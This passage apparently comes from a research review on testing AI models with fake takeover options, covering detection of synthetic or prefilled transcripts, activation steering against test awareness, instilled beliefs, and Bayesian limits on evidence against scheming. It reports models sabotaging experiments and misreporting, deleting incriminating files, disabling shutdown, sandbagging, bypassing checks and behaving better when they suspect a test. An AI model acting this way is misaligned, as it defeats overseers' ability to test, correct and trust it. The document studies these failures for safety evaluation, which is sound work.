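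Opus 4.8 could often spot invented material even when the task itself gave no clue. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model distinguished real sessions from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. If the two groups were the same size, 79% corresponds to an advantage of 0.58. In a similar comparison in the institute's earlier study, the best model reached 62%. Newer models may therefore detect reproductions that earlier ones found quite convincing.

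### Recognising another model's words

A replayed session contains replies that the tested model did not write, and the model may notice. A prefill is text that testers place in a conversation as if the model had written it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured models' ability to notice prefills.

A model may reject a prefill because it dislikes the content, not because it recognises that someone else wrote it. To reduce this problem, the researchers started with 1,527 trivial choices, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. They inserted reasoning or an answer in favour of the option the model did not prefer, then asked whether any of its earlier text had come from somebody else. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions,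 depending on the method, and never disowned its own text. With the strongest prompting they tried, it recognised inserted reasoning 95% of the time.

Results on realistic transcripts were much less consistent. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own work in coding sessions but close to chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages, which Opus 4.5 cited as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded, and Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

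To remove such differences, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, in which one assistant reply was either the original or a replacement from another source. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80, which implies an advantage of at least 0.37. The conversations came from existing public collections, so the tested model had not written the original replies either. The experiment shows mainly that models can detect a replaced reply in a conversation they did not take part in. This is directly relevant to inserted takeover options, but less so to a plain replay, in which a single older model may have written all the earlier replies.

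Models rarely mention what they notice. When the researchers simply asked them to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced reply, and they seldom did. The UK AI Security Institute runs a test in which the model has to continue from inserted reasoning and actions that begin an attempt to sabotage safety research. Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion of a test in 1.2% of these runs, compared with 26.3% in a version without the inserted beginning. The lower rate doesn't show that the inserted version is more convincing, because a model can be suspicious without saying so. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 said, when asked, that 88% of the misbehaving transcripts were not its own. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 actually behaving that badly, so they could not measure how often it would have wrongly denied writing one.

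Testers could make the borrowed words less conspicuous by rewriting the earlier replies in the new model's style. Wang and colleagues found that style was a major clue, and that Claude models noticed inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it. They noticed it less often when the rephrasing imitated examples of the tested model's own writing. Testers would still have to check that the rewriting added no new clues. Another model's words also don't prove that a conversation is a test, because a real user may switch models partway through. How reassuring this is depends on how often users switch in the situations that matter.

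### Old dates and private data

A recorded session is also tied to its original date, so replaying it on a computer with today's date would create a contradiction. Anthropic describes the same contradiction in a training task that was not a replay. The task asked an early version of Opus 4.8 to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model speculated that a grader's computer might have its clock set earlier.

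Setting the clock back removes the contradiction, and OpenAI's tool simulator uses code from the time of the session for a similar reason. But a new model may have been trained on text written after the session took place. If the user mentions an election next month and the model already knows the result, it can be fairly sure that the conversation is not live. This is a problem with old public collections but mostly not with recent records, since developers usually stop collecting training data some months before releasing a model.

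OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models, after automatically removing identifying information, including account details. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. These exclusions protect users but make the sample less representative. Some of them probably remove the settings in which agents have the most access. Outside testers could not have used these conversations or the agent sessions, which came from OpenAI's own staff.

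To find out how well an outsider could make such forecasts, OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons. Public records are therefore useful for independently checking common chat failures. The researchers caution that nobody has shown they work as well for agents, which are the systems most likely to meet a takeover option.

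### Cost and coverage

The replay system is expensive to build, but developers only have to build it once. They can then test each new model on fresh conversations with the same graders, and improve coverage by spending more on computing. With invented scenarios, people have to think of each failure and write a situation that might produce it, and models eventually learn to pass the old ones. For common misbehaviour, replay is probably the better investment for any developer that has the data.

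A small team testing takeover options can invent a scenario about stolen credentials without waiting for one to turn up in 30 million conversations, and can then vary the size of the temptation. However, the team can't use that scenario to estimate how often a model will meet such a temptation in real use, and the model may recognise it as a test. Inserting the temptation into a real session takes more work than writing a scenario from scratch, because someone has to find a suitable session and make the addition fit. But the testers then have to invent only a small part of what the model sees, and they know which part to check.

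## Changing what the model believes about its situation

Testers who can't build a convincing enough scenario can try to change what the model believes about it. They can alter the model's activations while it runs so that a test seems real, or train it to hold different beliefs about who is judging it. Under a more recent proposal, testers would leave those beliefs unchanged and train the model to behave in tests it recognises as it would in real situations.

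All of these methods change the model, and the advantage bound holds only if the model given real options is the same one that was tested on fakes. Testers therefore can't use a steered model's misbehaviour rate in the formula, but they can use that rate to find out whether good behaviour on a fake option depended on recognising it as fake.

### How steering works

A probe measures the model's activations along a direction, and steering adds that direction to the activations while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a typical method, using prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues.

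1. Researchers write 16 pairs of short prompts. In one pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator.
2. As Nguyen and colleagues did for their probe, they subtract one average activation from the other, here "evaluator" from "real user", using the last token of each prompt.
3. They scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction v, and measure m, the average length of the model's activations on a reference set of prompts.
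4. While the model works through a test, they replace its activations a at the chosen layer with a + αmv. A positive α pushes the model towards "real user" and a negative α towards "evaluator".
5. They compare its behaviour with and without the change.

If α is 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. The vector has no effect if α is too small and stops the model from working properly if α is too large. Qwen3-32B, for example, returned empty answers at some combinations of strength and layer. Researchers mostly find a usable strength by trial and error.

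### A model whose real behaviour is known

To check that steering works, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) made one by training a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters to add type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles. They are harmless and easy to count. The training documents also taught the model that a certain cue always meant a test.

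Steering towards "real use" made the model write code as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present. The researchers had computed the direction from the original model, before this training, so it could not have encoded the habit that training produced. Developers might be able to do the same, taking a direction from an early version of a model and using it on a later one that has learned to treat tests differently.

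The experiment is still an easy case, because none of the model's goals depend on type hints and the researchers had taught it a simple rule linking tests to behaviour. A scheming model's good behaviour might depend on several beliefs, such as whether anyone is watching and whether an escape would succeed, and steering along one direction may not change them all.

Testers also can't conclude that steering has worked just because the model stops mentioning tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams rewrote the reasoning of a Nemotron model with the type-hint habit until they could detect no remarks about evaluation. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

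### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes steering a leading model whose real behaviour nobody knew in advance. The researchers chose fourteen directions. Ten were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts people can try to interpret, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and another announcing a real one.

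They suppressed each direction in turn on 100 honeypot prompts. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made it voice suspicion significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, but the rate was between 0 and 5% for most directions and 8 to 9% at its highest. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength as the chosen features reduced suspicion less and produced no misbehaviour.

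In one scenario, the model could delete files that incriminated it, and the deletion would not be logged because it would happen during a maintenance window. Without steering, the model refused at length and did not mention a test. After the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken suspicion of a test contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model was unusual in not discussing whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

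The random features are also a weaker check on the file deletion than on the other examples. Anthropic matched their strength to that of the ten chosen features, but did not use that strength for the four directions from prompt pairs, one of which produced the file deletion.

The effect varied widely between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. On a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases misbehaved more than the older Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots, a rate the final version of Sonnet 4.5 never exceeded. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the model's improvement during training. It adds that the model was not necessarily being deceptive,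 since noticing a test might just remind it of its principles.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It suppressed the directions for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Overall misbehaviour in its audits rose moderately but stayed below the unsteered rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Steering had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

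The small change in power-seeking is the most relevant result for takeover options, and it is reassuring if the steering worked. But the audits may have contained little worth seizing, or the model may have still suspected a test in a way the three directions didn't capture. The evidence in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is also mixed, as Anthropic found that this model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

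### Steering can raise or lower compliance

If models generally behaved well because they recognised tests, steering them to be less aware of tests should make them behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that the effect depends on the model. They trained a probe on passages in which three open reasoning models did or didn't wonder about being tested. They then edited the models' weights by adding or subtracting the probe's "aware" direction in the 800 rows most closely aligned with it.

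The compliance test gave each model 150 pairs of harmful tasks, each of which it could carry out with a single tool call. One task asked for a fake transcript from Stanford University, and its twin asked for one from "Test University". The table gives percentages. The awareness figures come from a separate set of prompts.

| Model | Steering | Voiced awareness | Did real task | Did hypothetical task |
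|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | None | 17.7 | 36.2 | 69.7 |
| | Less aware | 0.8 | 28.8 | 53.0 |
| | More aware | 57.9 | 56.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 22.9 | 20.1 | 37.5 |
| | Less aware | 6.2 | 41.8 | 68.0 |
| | More aware | 44.7 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 11.7 | 12.0 | 20.8 |
| | Less aware | 0.9 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| | More aware | 27.9 | 27.5 | 40.2 |

QwQ complied less when it was less aware of being tested, as if it assumed that its actions in a test had no consequences. Qwen3 complied about twice as often under the same change, which looks more like it had been behaving well because it recognised the test. A developer who assumed all models react to tests in the same way would correct one of these results in the wrong direction.

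The Qwen3 result calls for caution. The edits that made models less aware could be about five times as strong as those that made them more aware, so they were more likely to cause damage. Abdelnabi and Salem report no comparison with random directions in their main experiments. They also found that steering had no significant effect on compliance when a judge model scored answers to two other sets of harmful requests, and suggest this may be because long, partly compliant answers were hard to score.

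Results may differ between models partly because the models differ in what they think the test is for. In the FORTRESS experiment, Qwen3-32B complied much more often when it suspected a test of ability than when it suspected a test of safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also reports that steering away from awareness did not reduce these suspicions evenly. Among runs that still voiced a suspicion, the share concerned only with ability fell from 28.9% to 18.7%, while the share concerned only with safety fell from 43.9% to 37.7%. The same steering could therefore affect two models differently if they started with different mixtures of suspicions.

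### Controls for steering

A large change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that a change of belief caused it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), unsteered Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed self-preservation in 33.2% of cases. Steering to suppress awareness lowered this to 22.4%, but steering to increase awareness also lowered it, to 27.0%. If the belief alone had been responsible, steering in opposite directions should probably have had opposite effects, although this model's results varied a lot.

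The usual safeguard is to repeat the experiment with random directions of equal strength. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* did this with 24 random directions and fixed the criteria for success in advance. The researcher told Llama 3.1 8B to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, then steered it along a direction that distinguished test-like from real-seeming prompts with an AUC of about 0.81. At the layer chosen in advance, moving from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other changed accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. At a later layer it changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction, and random directions did just as much. Without the controls, someone might have reported that as a real effect. (The steering was gentle, so a stronger push might still have worked.)

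*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reported more encouraging results when it steered the same Llama model at several layers. Steering changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, and random directions reproduced none of these changes. But a random direction may be too easy a control, since it need not correspond to anything the model represents. A harder comparison uses a direction with a clear meaning unrelated to tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived such directions from contrasting pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

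Using meaningful but unrelated directions as controls can change a test's conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach in the blackmail scenario on GLM-5, a large open model. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* cites this work as evidence that unrelated control directions can have as much effect as directions built to suppress awareness. Testers should therefore use several meaningful controls and check whether the awareness direction has more effect than the strongest of them.

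Even a direction that outperforms every control may affect compliance directly, rather than by changing whether the model believes it is being tested. If the prompts that announce a test also evoke caution and rules, subtracting the resulting direction would make the model less cautious whether or not its belief changed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out, though its prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad conduct. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) shows that such concepts are hard to separate. In gpt-oss-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

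One way to check whether steering directly affects compliance is to apply it to harmful requests from real use where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If the model had no suspicion to suppress, steering that changes only this belief should not change how often it refuses. If it refuses less often, some of the drop in refusals on the fake options is probably also a side effect of steering.

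Testers should also measure general ability at the same steering strength, since a confused model may misbehave by accident. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that its steering modestly reduced accuracy. Anthropic left out garbled transcripts, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly.

A sentence in the prompt can sometimes work better than steering. Donnelly and colleagues studied a model that prints a section sign when it believes it is under evaluation. They found that a note saying "not an evaluation" suppressed the sign more effectively than any steering direction they tried. A note saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. But a model that distrusts its testers has little reason to believe either note.

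### Using steering on a fake takeover option

Testers can use steering to check a result they already have. Suppose the agent repairing the backup script leaves the administrator credentials alone in all 200 runs. The testers run it 200 more times while steering it towards "real use", and it takes the credentials 18 times. When they steer it with ten control directions at the same strength, it takes them at most twice per direction. It still repairs the script as well as before. Its restraint in the original runs probably depended on recognising the test, so the testers should not count those runs as strong evidence of how it would behave with real credentials.

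They should not treat 18 in 200 as an estimate of the real rate either. The steered model may misbehave more than the normal model would in real use, because steering has made it less cautious, or less, because it is still somewhat suspicious. They can conclude that this fake needs more work, or that they need another source of evidence.

If steering changes nothing, the model's good behaviour may not have depended on recognising the test, or the steering may have failed to change the relevant belief. Testers can make this result more informative by training a copy of the model to take the credentials only when it thinks the situation is real. If steering makes the copy take them but doesn't change the original's behaviour, testers have some reason to think it would also have exposed the original if the original were behaving well only because it recognised the test. This evidence is weaker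 if the original hides its suspicion in a way the copy doesn't.

### Beliefs instilled by training

Testers can also change a belief before the test begins. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, to find out whether models try to please whatever is scoring them. Writing the scorer's preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may recognise it as a trap. In one example, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer.

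The researchers instead trained models on invented articles, memos and other documents written as if the desired belief were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described only what people or graders preferred. They never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might then have simply copied the behaviour.

Each model learned two conflicting preferences at once. If it learned only that the grader liked a certain style of code, it might assume that users liked it too and adopt the style for their sake. So one copy learned that the grader preferred style X and users preferred style Y, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style X, the measure is

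R(grader prefers X, users prefer Y) − R(grader prefers Y, users prefer X).

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that a change could still show up in a style that was already very common or very rare.

The researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested the method on all three. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four kinds of coding task. The researchers think this model had learned its preference less well and had kept the original model's lean towards the grader.

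They then applied the method to versions of o3 from the stretch of ability training in which its metagaming had increased. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the researchers reversed those preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions also widened from the early version to the late one in a second task, about falsifying a log.

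Unlike in the blackmail comparison, the researchers chose which beliefs to teach each copy, but the documents may have taught more than they intended. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than before the training, perhaps because the documents had made honesty more prominent in general. The models also didn't always recall what they had learned during the coding tasks.

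Højmark and colleagues suggest using the method to study other tendencies that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure. Testers might teach one copy of a model that developers often plant credentials as a test and another copy that they never do, then give both the same scenario with a fake takeover option. A large difference in behaviour would show that the model's restraint depends on what it thinks developers do. Nobody has reported this experiment, and it would be harder than the coding experiments because a model that examined the credentials closely might find evidence against its new belief.

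### Training a model to cooperate with its testers

Jasmine Li and Alex Turner argue that controlling what a model believes will get harder as models get better at gathering information. They propose training it to be "evaluation-cooperative", which means helping testers form accurate beliefs about how it behaves in real use. A cooperative model that recognised a test would behave as it would anywhere else. They don't think the model has to be well-intentioned in general for this to work. They compare the idea to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. A jailbreak can make a model help with one crime without making it willing to commit crimes everywhere, so perhaps training can make an otherwise untrustworthy model honest in tests.

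They compared how a model behaved in runs where it said it was being tested and runs where it didn't say so. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for the model that Hua and colleagues trained to use type hints in tests and emoji with real users.

| Change to the model | Type hints | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| Training on unrelated facts | 40.2 | 60.1 |
| Prompt asking it to cooperate | 8.9 | 23.3 |
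| Training to cooperate | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Steering | 2.2 | 12.2 |

*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* compares misbehaviour in runs where the model was aware of being tested with misbehaviour in runs where it was not. In five of seven settings, training on documents about cooperation closed 70 to 100% of the gap between them. In the other two, it did about as well as training on unrelated facts. Li and Turner say the gap usually closed because misbehaviour in the aware runs moved towards the level in the unaware runs, as expected if the models had stopped behaving better for the test.

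The results with prompts are harder to interpret. In the blackmail scenario and similar ones, a prompt asking GLM-5.1 to cooperate reduced the gap from 8.9 points to almost nothing. But a prompt telling it not to cooperate also reduced the gap, to 0.5, so the request for cooperation may have had little to do with the change. The measure also depends on whether models mention that they recognise a test. A model that recognised every test, never mentioned it and always behaved well would have no gap.

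Training a model to cooperate with tests, by acting in them as it would in real use, could also remove a useful restraint. A model that mistook a real takeover option for a test might refuse it, but after this training it might accept. Testers should therefore check how a cooperative model responds to fake takeover options before its developer gives it more access.

None of these experiments involved a model known to want to defeat its testers. The type-hint model had nothing to lose by dropping its habit, whereas a schemer would lose its chance of release if it showed what it would do with a takeover option. Training might still give a schemer a strong enough habit of cooperating in tests, but long training towards other goals could override that habit. A schemer would also have reason to fake the habit, so asking the model whether it is cooperating would not help. Testers could use steering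 to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. A cooperative model should behave the same with or without steering, but so would a schemer if the steering failed to remove its suspicion.

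## What good and bad behaviour on a fake option shows

If a model cannot tell fake takeover options from the real ones it will meet, its behaviour on the fakes is a fair sample of what it would do on real ones. Testers can still draw the wrong conclusion if the sample is too small or if they misunderstand why the model behaved as it did.

### How many clean tests are enough

If a model misbehaves on a share p of options, its chance of passing n independent tests without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. When testers see no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, which is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, so the model could still misbehave on about 300 of 100,000 real options.

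In his 2024 proposal, Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, in which a model faces one fake option and then a million real ones. A model that misbehaves 0.1% of the time has a 99.9% chance of passing the test, and will then misbehave on about 1,000 of the real options.

What good behaviour on fake options shows depends on how many fakes there are compared with real options. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, by Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that a developer could probably afford to test a model on 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive after release. At that ratio, a clean result is consistent with about 3,000 failures after release, however many tests the developer runs. Testing gives much more assurance if real takeover options are rare. A model that has passed 1,000 fakes and will meet only ten real options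 has at most about a 3% chance of misbehaving on at least one of them. To get the same assurance for 100,000 real options, testers would need about ten million clean tests.

The tests also have to be independent. Testers might reach 1,000 tests by running 50 scenarios 20 times each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have in effect run only 50 tests, and the upper limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Models vary from run to run, so the right figure is usually between the two.

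Published experiments are often far smaller than this. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a scenario where an AI research agent has objected to an experiment and could secretly sabotage it. They ran each model 20 times, and ten never sabotaged it. For any one of those ten, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Pooling their 200 runs lowers the limit to about 1.5%, but only for the ten models' average rate. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but not which model is worse.

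Good behaviour also shows little if the model was unable to take the option. An agent may leave administrator credentials alone because it can't work out how to log in, and a more capable successor might be able to. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* acknowledges that ability and willingness are hard to separate in its tests.

Testers may be able to find rare behaviour with less computation. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes comparing a model before and after a training run and exaggerating the difference as the model writes. Behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can then appear within far fewer. But testers would learn only that training had shifted the model towards bad behaviour. They couldn't use the exaggerated model's failure rate to estimate that of the model they plan to release.

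### How strongly a clean result counts against scheming

An upper limit on the failure rate doesn't tell a developer how likely it is that the model is a schemer. For that, the developer needs to know how often schemers and other models would pass. Shlegeris supposes that 20% of models are schemers and that a developer wants tests that block 95% of schemers and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, such tests would give these results:

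| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 schemers | 190 | 10 |
| 800 other models | 80 | 720 |

Ten of the 730 models that pass are schemers, or about 1.4%. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a non-schemer passes divided by the chance that a schemer does, or 0.9/0.05 = 18. The odds against scheming were 4 to 1 before the tests, and passing multiplies them by 18, to 72 to 1.

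Shlegeris thinks that tests of this kind might achieve a ratio of 2, but that even 10 would be really hard to reach. The starting estimate of 20% is only an illustration. Carlsmith's 2023 estimate was about 25%, for somewhat different systems, and *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. The next table shows the chance that a model is a schemer after it passes the test.

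| Chance before testing | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 9 | Ratio of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.1% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Within these ranges, the quality of the tests matters much more than the starting estimate. A technique that gives the right verdict 90% of the time for both kinds of model would have a ratio of 9, which would still fall short of Shlegeris's target.

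A high ratio is hard to reach because it requires testers to be very confident in their method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, for some unforeseen reason, the fakes don't work on schemers at all, so schemers pass as often as other models. The ratio then can't exceed 10, even if the tests would otherwise catch every schemer. In general, if the chance of such a failure is q, the ratio can't exceed 1/q. A ratio of 18 requires q to be below about 6%, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce q.

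Good evidence that the model can't detect the fakes removes one large source of doubt, but only to the extent that the evidence is reliable. A scheming model might still wait for a better option, or misbehave too rarely for the sample to catch. Shlegeris also points out that developers often train models on artificial inputs much like the tests, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. This training may make a model more careful in that kind of situation than elsewhere. Avoiding it could be expensive, and a developer that wants its model to pass has a reason to do more of it.

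It may be just as hard to avoid blocking harmless models. Models make strange mistakes, and when one writes code with an obvious security hole, testers may be unable to agree on whether it did so deliberately. Searching harder for bad behaviour makes this worse, because a determined search can probably get any model to behave badly on some input. Even terrible behaviour may only mean that the testers confused the model. If they find nothing, they still can't be sure they looked hard enough. Nobody knows how much bad behaviour the same search would turn up in a similar model that wasn't scheming.

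Shlegeris therefore expects the final decision to be subjective. A developer would struggle to commit in advance to a rule for interpreting such messy evidence, and could then report whichever conclusion suited its interests.

The tests are still useful. Even a ratio of 2 cuts the chance of scheming from 20% to about 11%, which is worthwhile if the tests take little effort. MacDermott (2025) notes in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that a few decent detectors could together be as good as one very good one, provided they are independent. Four independent tests with a ratio of 2 would together have a ratio of 16. Four sets of fake options written by the same team would not be independent, so most of the other evidence would have to come from different methods, such as reading the model's internals.

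Failing a test may be strong evidence that a model is scheming even when passing is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and that 20% of schemers but only 0.1% of other models would respond to a fake option with an elaborate escape attempt. Seeing such an attempt would raise the chance of scheming to 98%, while not seeing one would lower it only to about 17%. Shlegeris thinks the weakest schemers might be careless enough to be caught this way, which he calls a huge win. He recommends that a reasonable developer in a hurry do some testing of this kind but put three times as much effort into other ways of limiting what a scheming model could do. Critics of current scheming tests quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* also want the tests done more rigorously, not abandoned.

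### Why a model took the option

Suppose the agent repairing the backup script uses the administrator credentials. This counts as misbehaviour in the advantage bound whatever the reason, but the developer needs to know the reason to decide what to do next. The agent may have mistaken the account for its own, or assumed that an order to fix the script gave it permission. It may have been playing a ruthless character described in its prompt. Or it may have known that its user would object and gone ahead anyway.

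*If we had a misalignment warning shot* classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model that acts deliberately will look for a way around it.

The same article lists ten alarming cases with benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even though their instructions told them to allow shutdown. They stopped doing this once researchers made clear that the instruction took priority over the maths. In another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment. It had often taken the document as an instruction to underperform, which may also explain some other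 apparent cases of sandbagging. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show what share of alarming behaviour is innocent.

A transcript alone often can't show what an agent intended. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that intent is a property of the relationship between a transcript and the agent that produced it, since two agents may fail a test with the same answers, one by mistake and the other on purpose. Testers therefore have to change the situation and see what the agent does. For the credentials, they might try the following.

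| Possible reason | Change to the scenario | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | Label the account clearly as someone else's | The agent stops using it |
| Confusion about permission | State that the agent may use only its own account | The agent stops using it |
| Role-play | Remove the ruthless character from the prompt | The agent stops using it |
| Intent | Make the account more valuable, or give the agent a way to hide its tracks | The agent uses it more often, or hides that it did |

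No single result would be conclusive. A deliberate agent might also stop when the prompt states the rule, because it infers from the rule that somebody will check.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation along these lines. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a software project. Existing errors in the code blocked the model from saving its work, and in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing them. This rate fell steadily as the researchers reduced the number of errors. When they described the same situation in the third person and asked what should be done, the model never recommended leaving the errors. It therefore seemed to be avoiding work, not misunderstanding the task. To test whether it knew the user would disapprove, the researchers let it choose how widely someone would review its work. It did not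 choose a narrow review more often after cheating.

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They accept that they could be wrong, because the model may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice of review. Their paper, *Model Incrimination*, studies six such situations and relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody has ground truth about a model's motives.

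A model's explanation of its own behaviour can suggest possible causes, but these need testing. In *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an e-mail to investors and found that the main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this or raised concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several other reasons as well.

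Role-play is especially hard to tell from intent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which a secret agent has reason to lie to the President about a security breach. The model lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it was probably writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. If a model can't tell a fake option from a real one, though, it is no more likely to treat the fake one as fiction than the real one, and a model that plays a ruthless character while holding real credentials does real damage.

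Lynch and colleagues report a case that is hard to explain as a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that open resistance to the experiment would fail and that it should intervene "subtly". It replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported that the run had gone normally, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. But it voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of the 20, more than any other model, so it may have been playing along with a story. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference.

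The developer may also have to convince other people that the model is misaligned. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that outsiders will find bad actions more persuasive than readings of a model's internals. It adds that testers must be able to show they didn't search too hard for those actions.

### Training on a failed fake

A developer whose model misuses the credentials will be tempted to train it on that scenario until it stops. This rewards the model for leaving the credentials alone, whatever its reason. The model might come to care whether it has permission, or it might only learn that stray credentials in a project folder are usually a trap. In the second case, it may still take real credentials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew more suspicious of honeypots like the ones in its training, which suggests that this is a practical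 risk.

After training on a fake, testers also need to measure the model's ability to detect fakes again, using ones it has never seen.

Developers can instead keep fake options out of training and use them only for validation, checking a finished model and discarding it if it fails. MacDermott shows how much difference this could make. Suppose only 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, meaning they have the motives the developer intended. 90% of aligned models pass a test and 90% of misaligned ones fail it, but a small adjustment is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

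- **Training on the test.** The developer penalises the model for failing. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is the small adjustment, so the model that comes out passes the test but probably still has only a 10% chance of being aligned.
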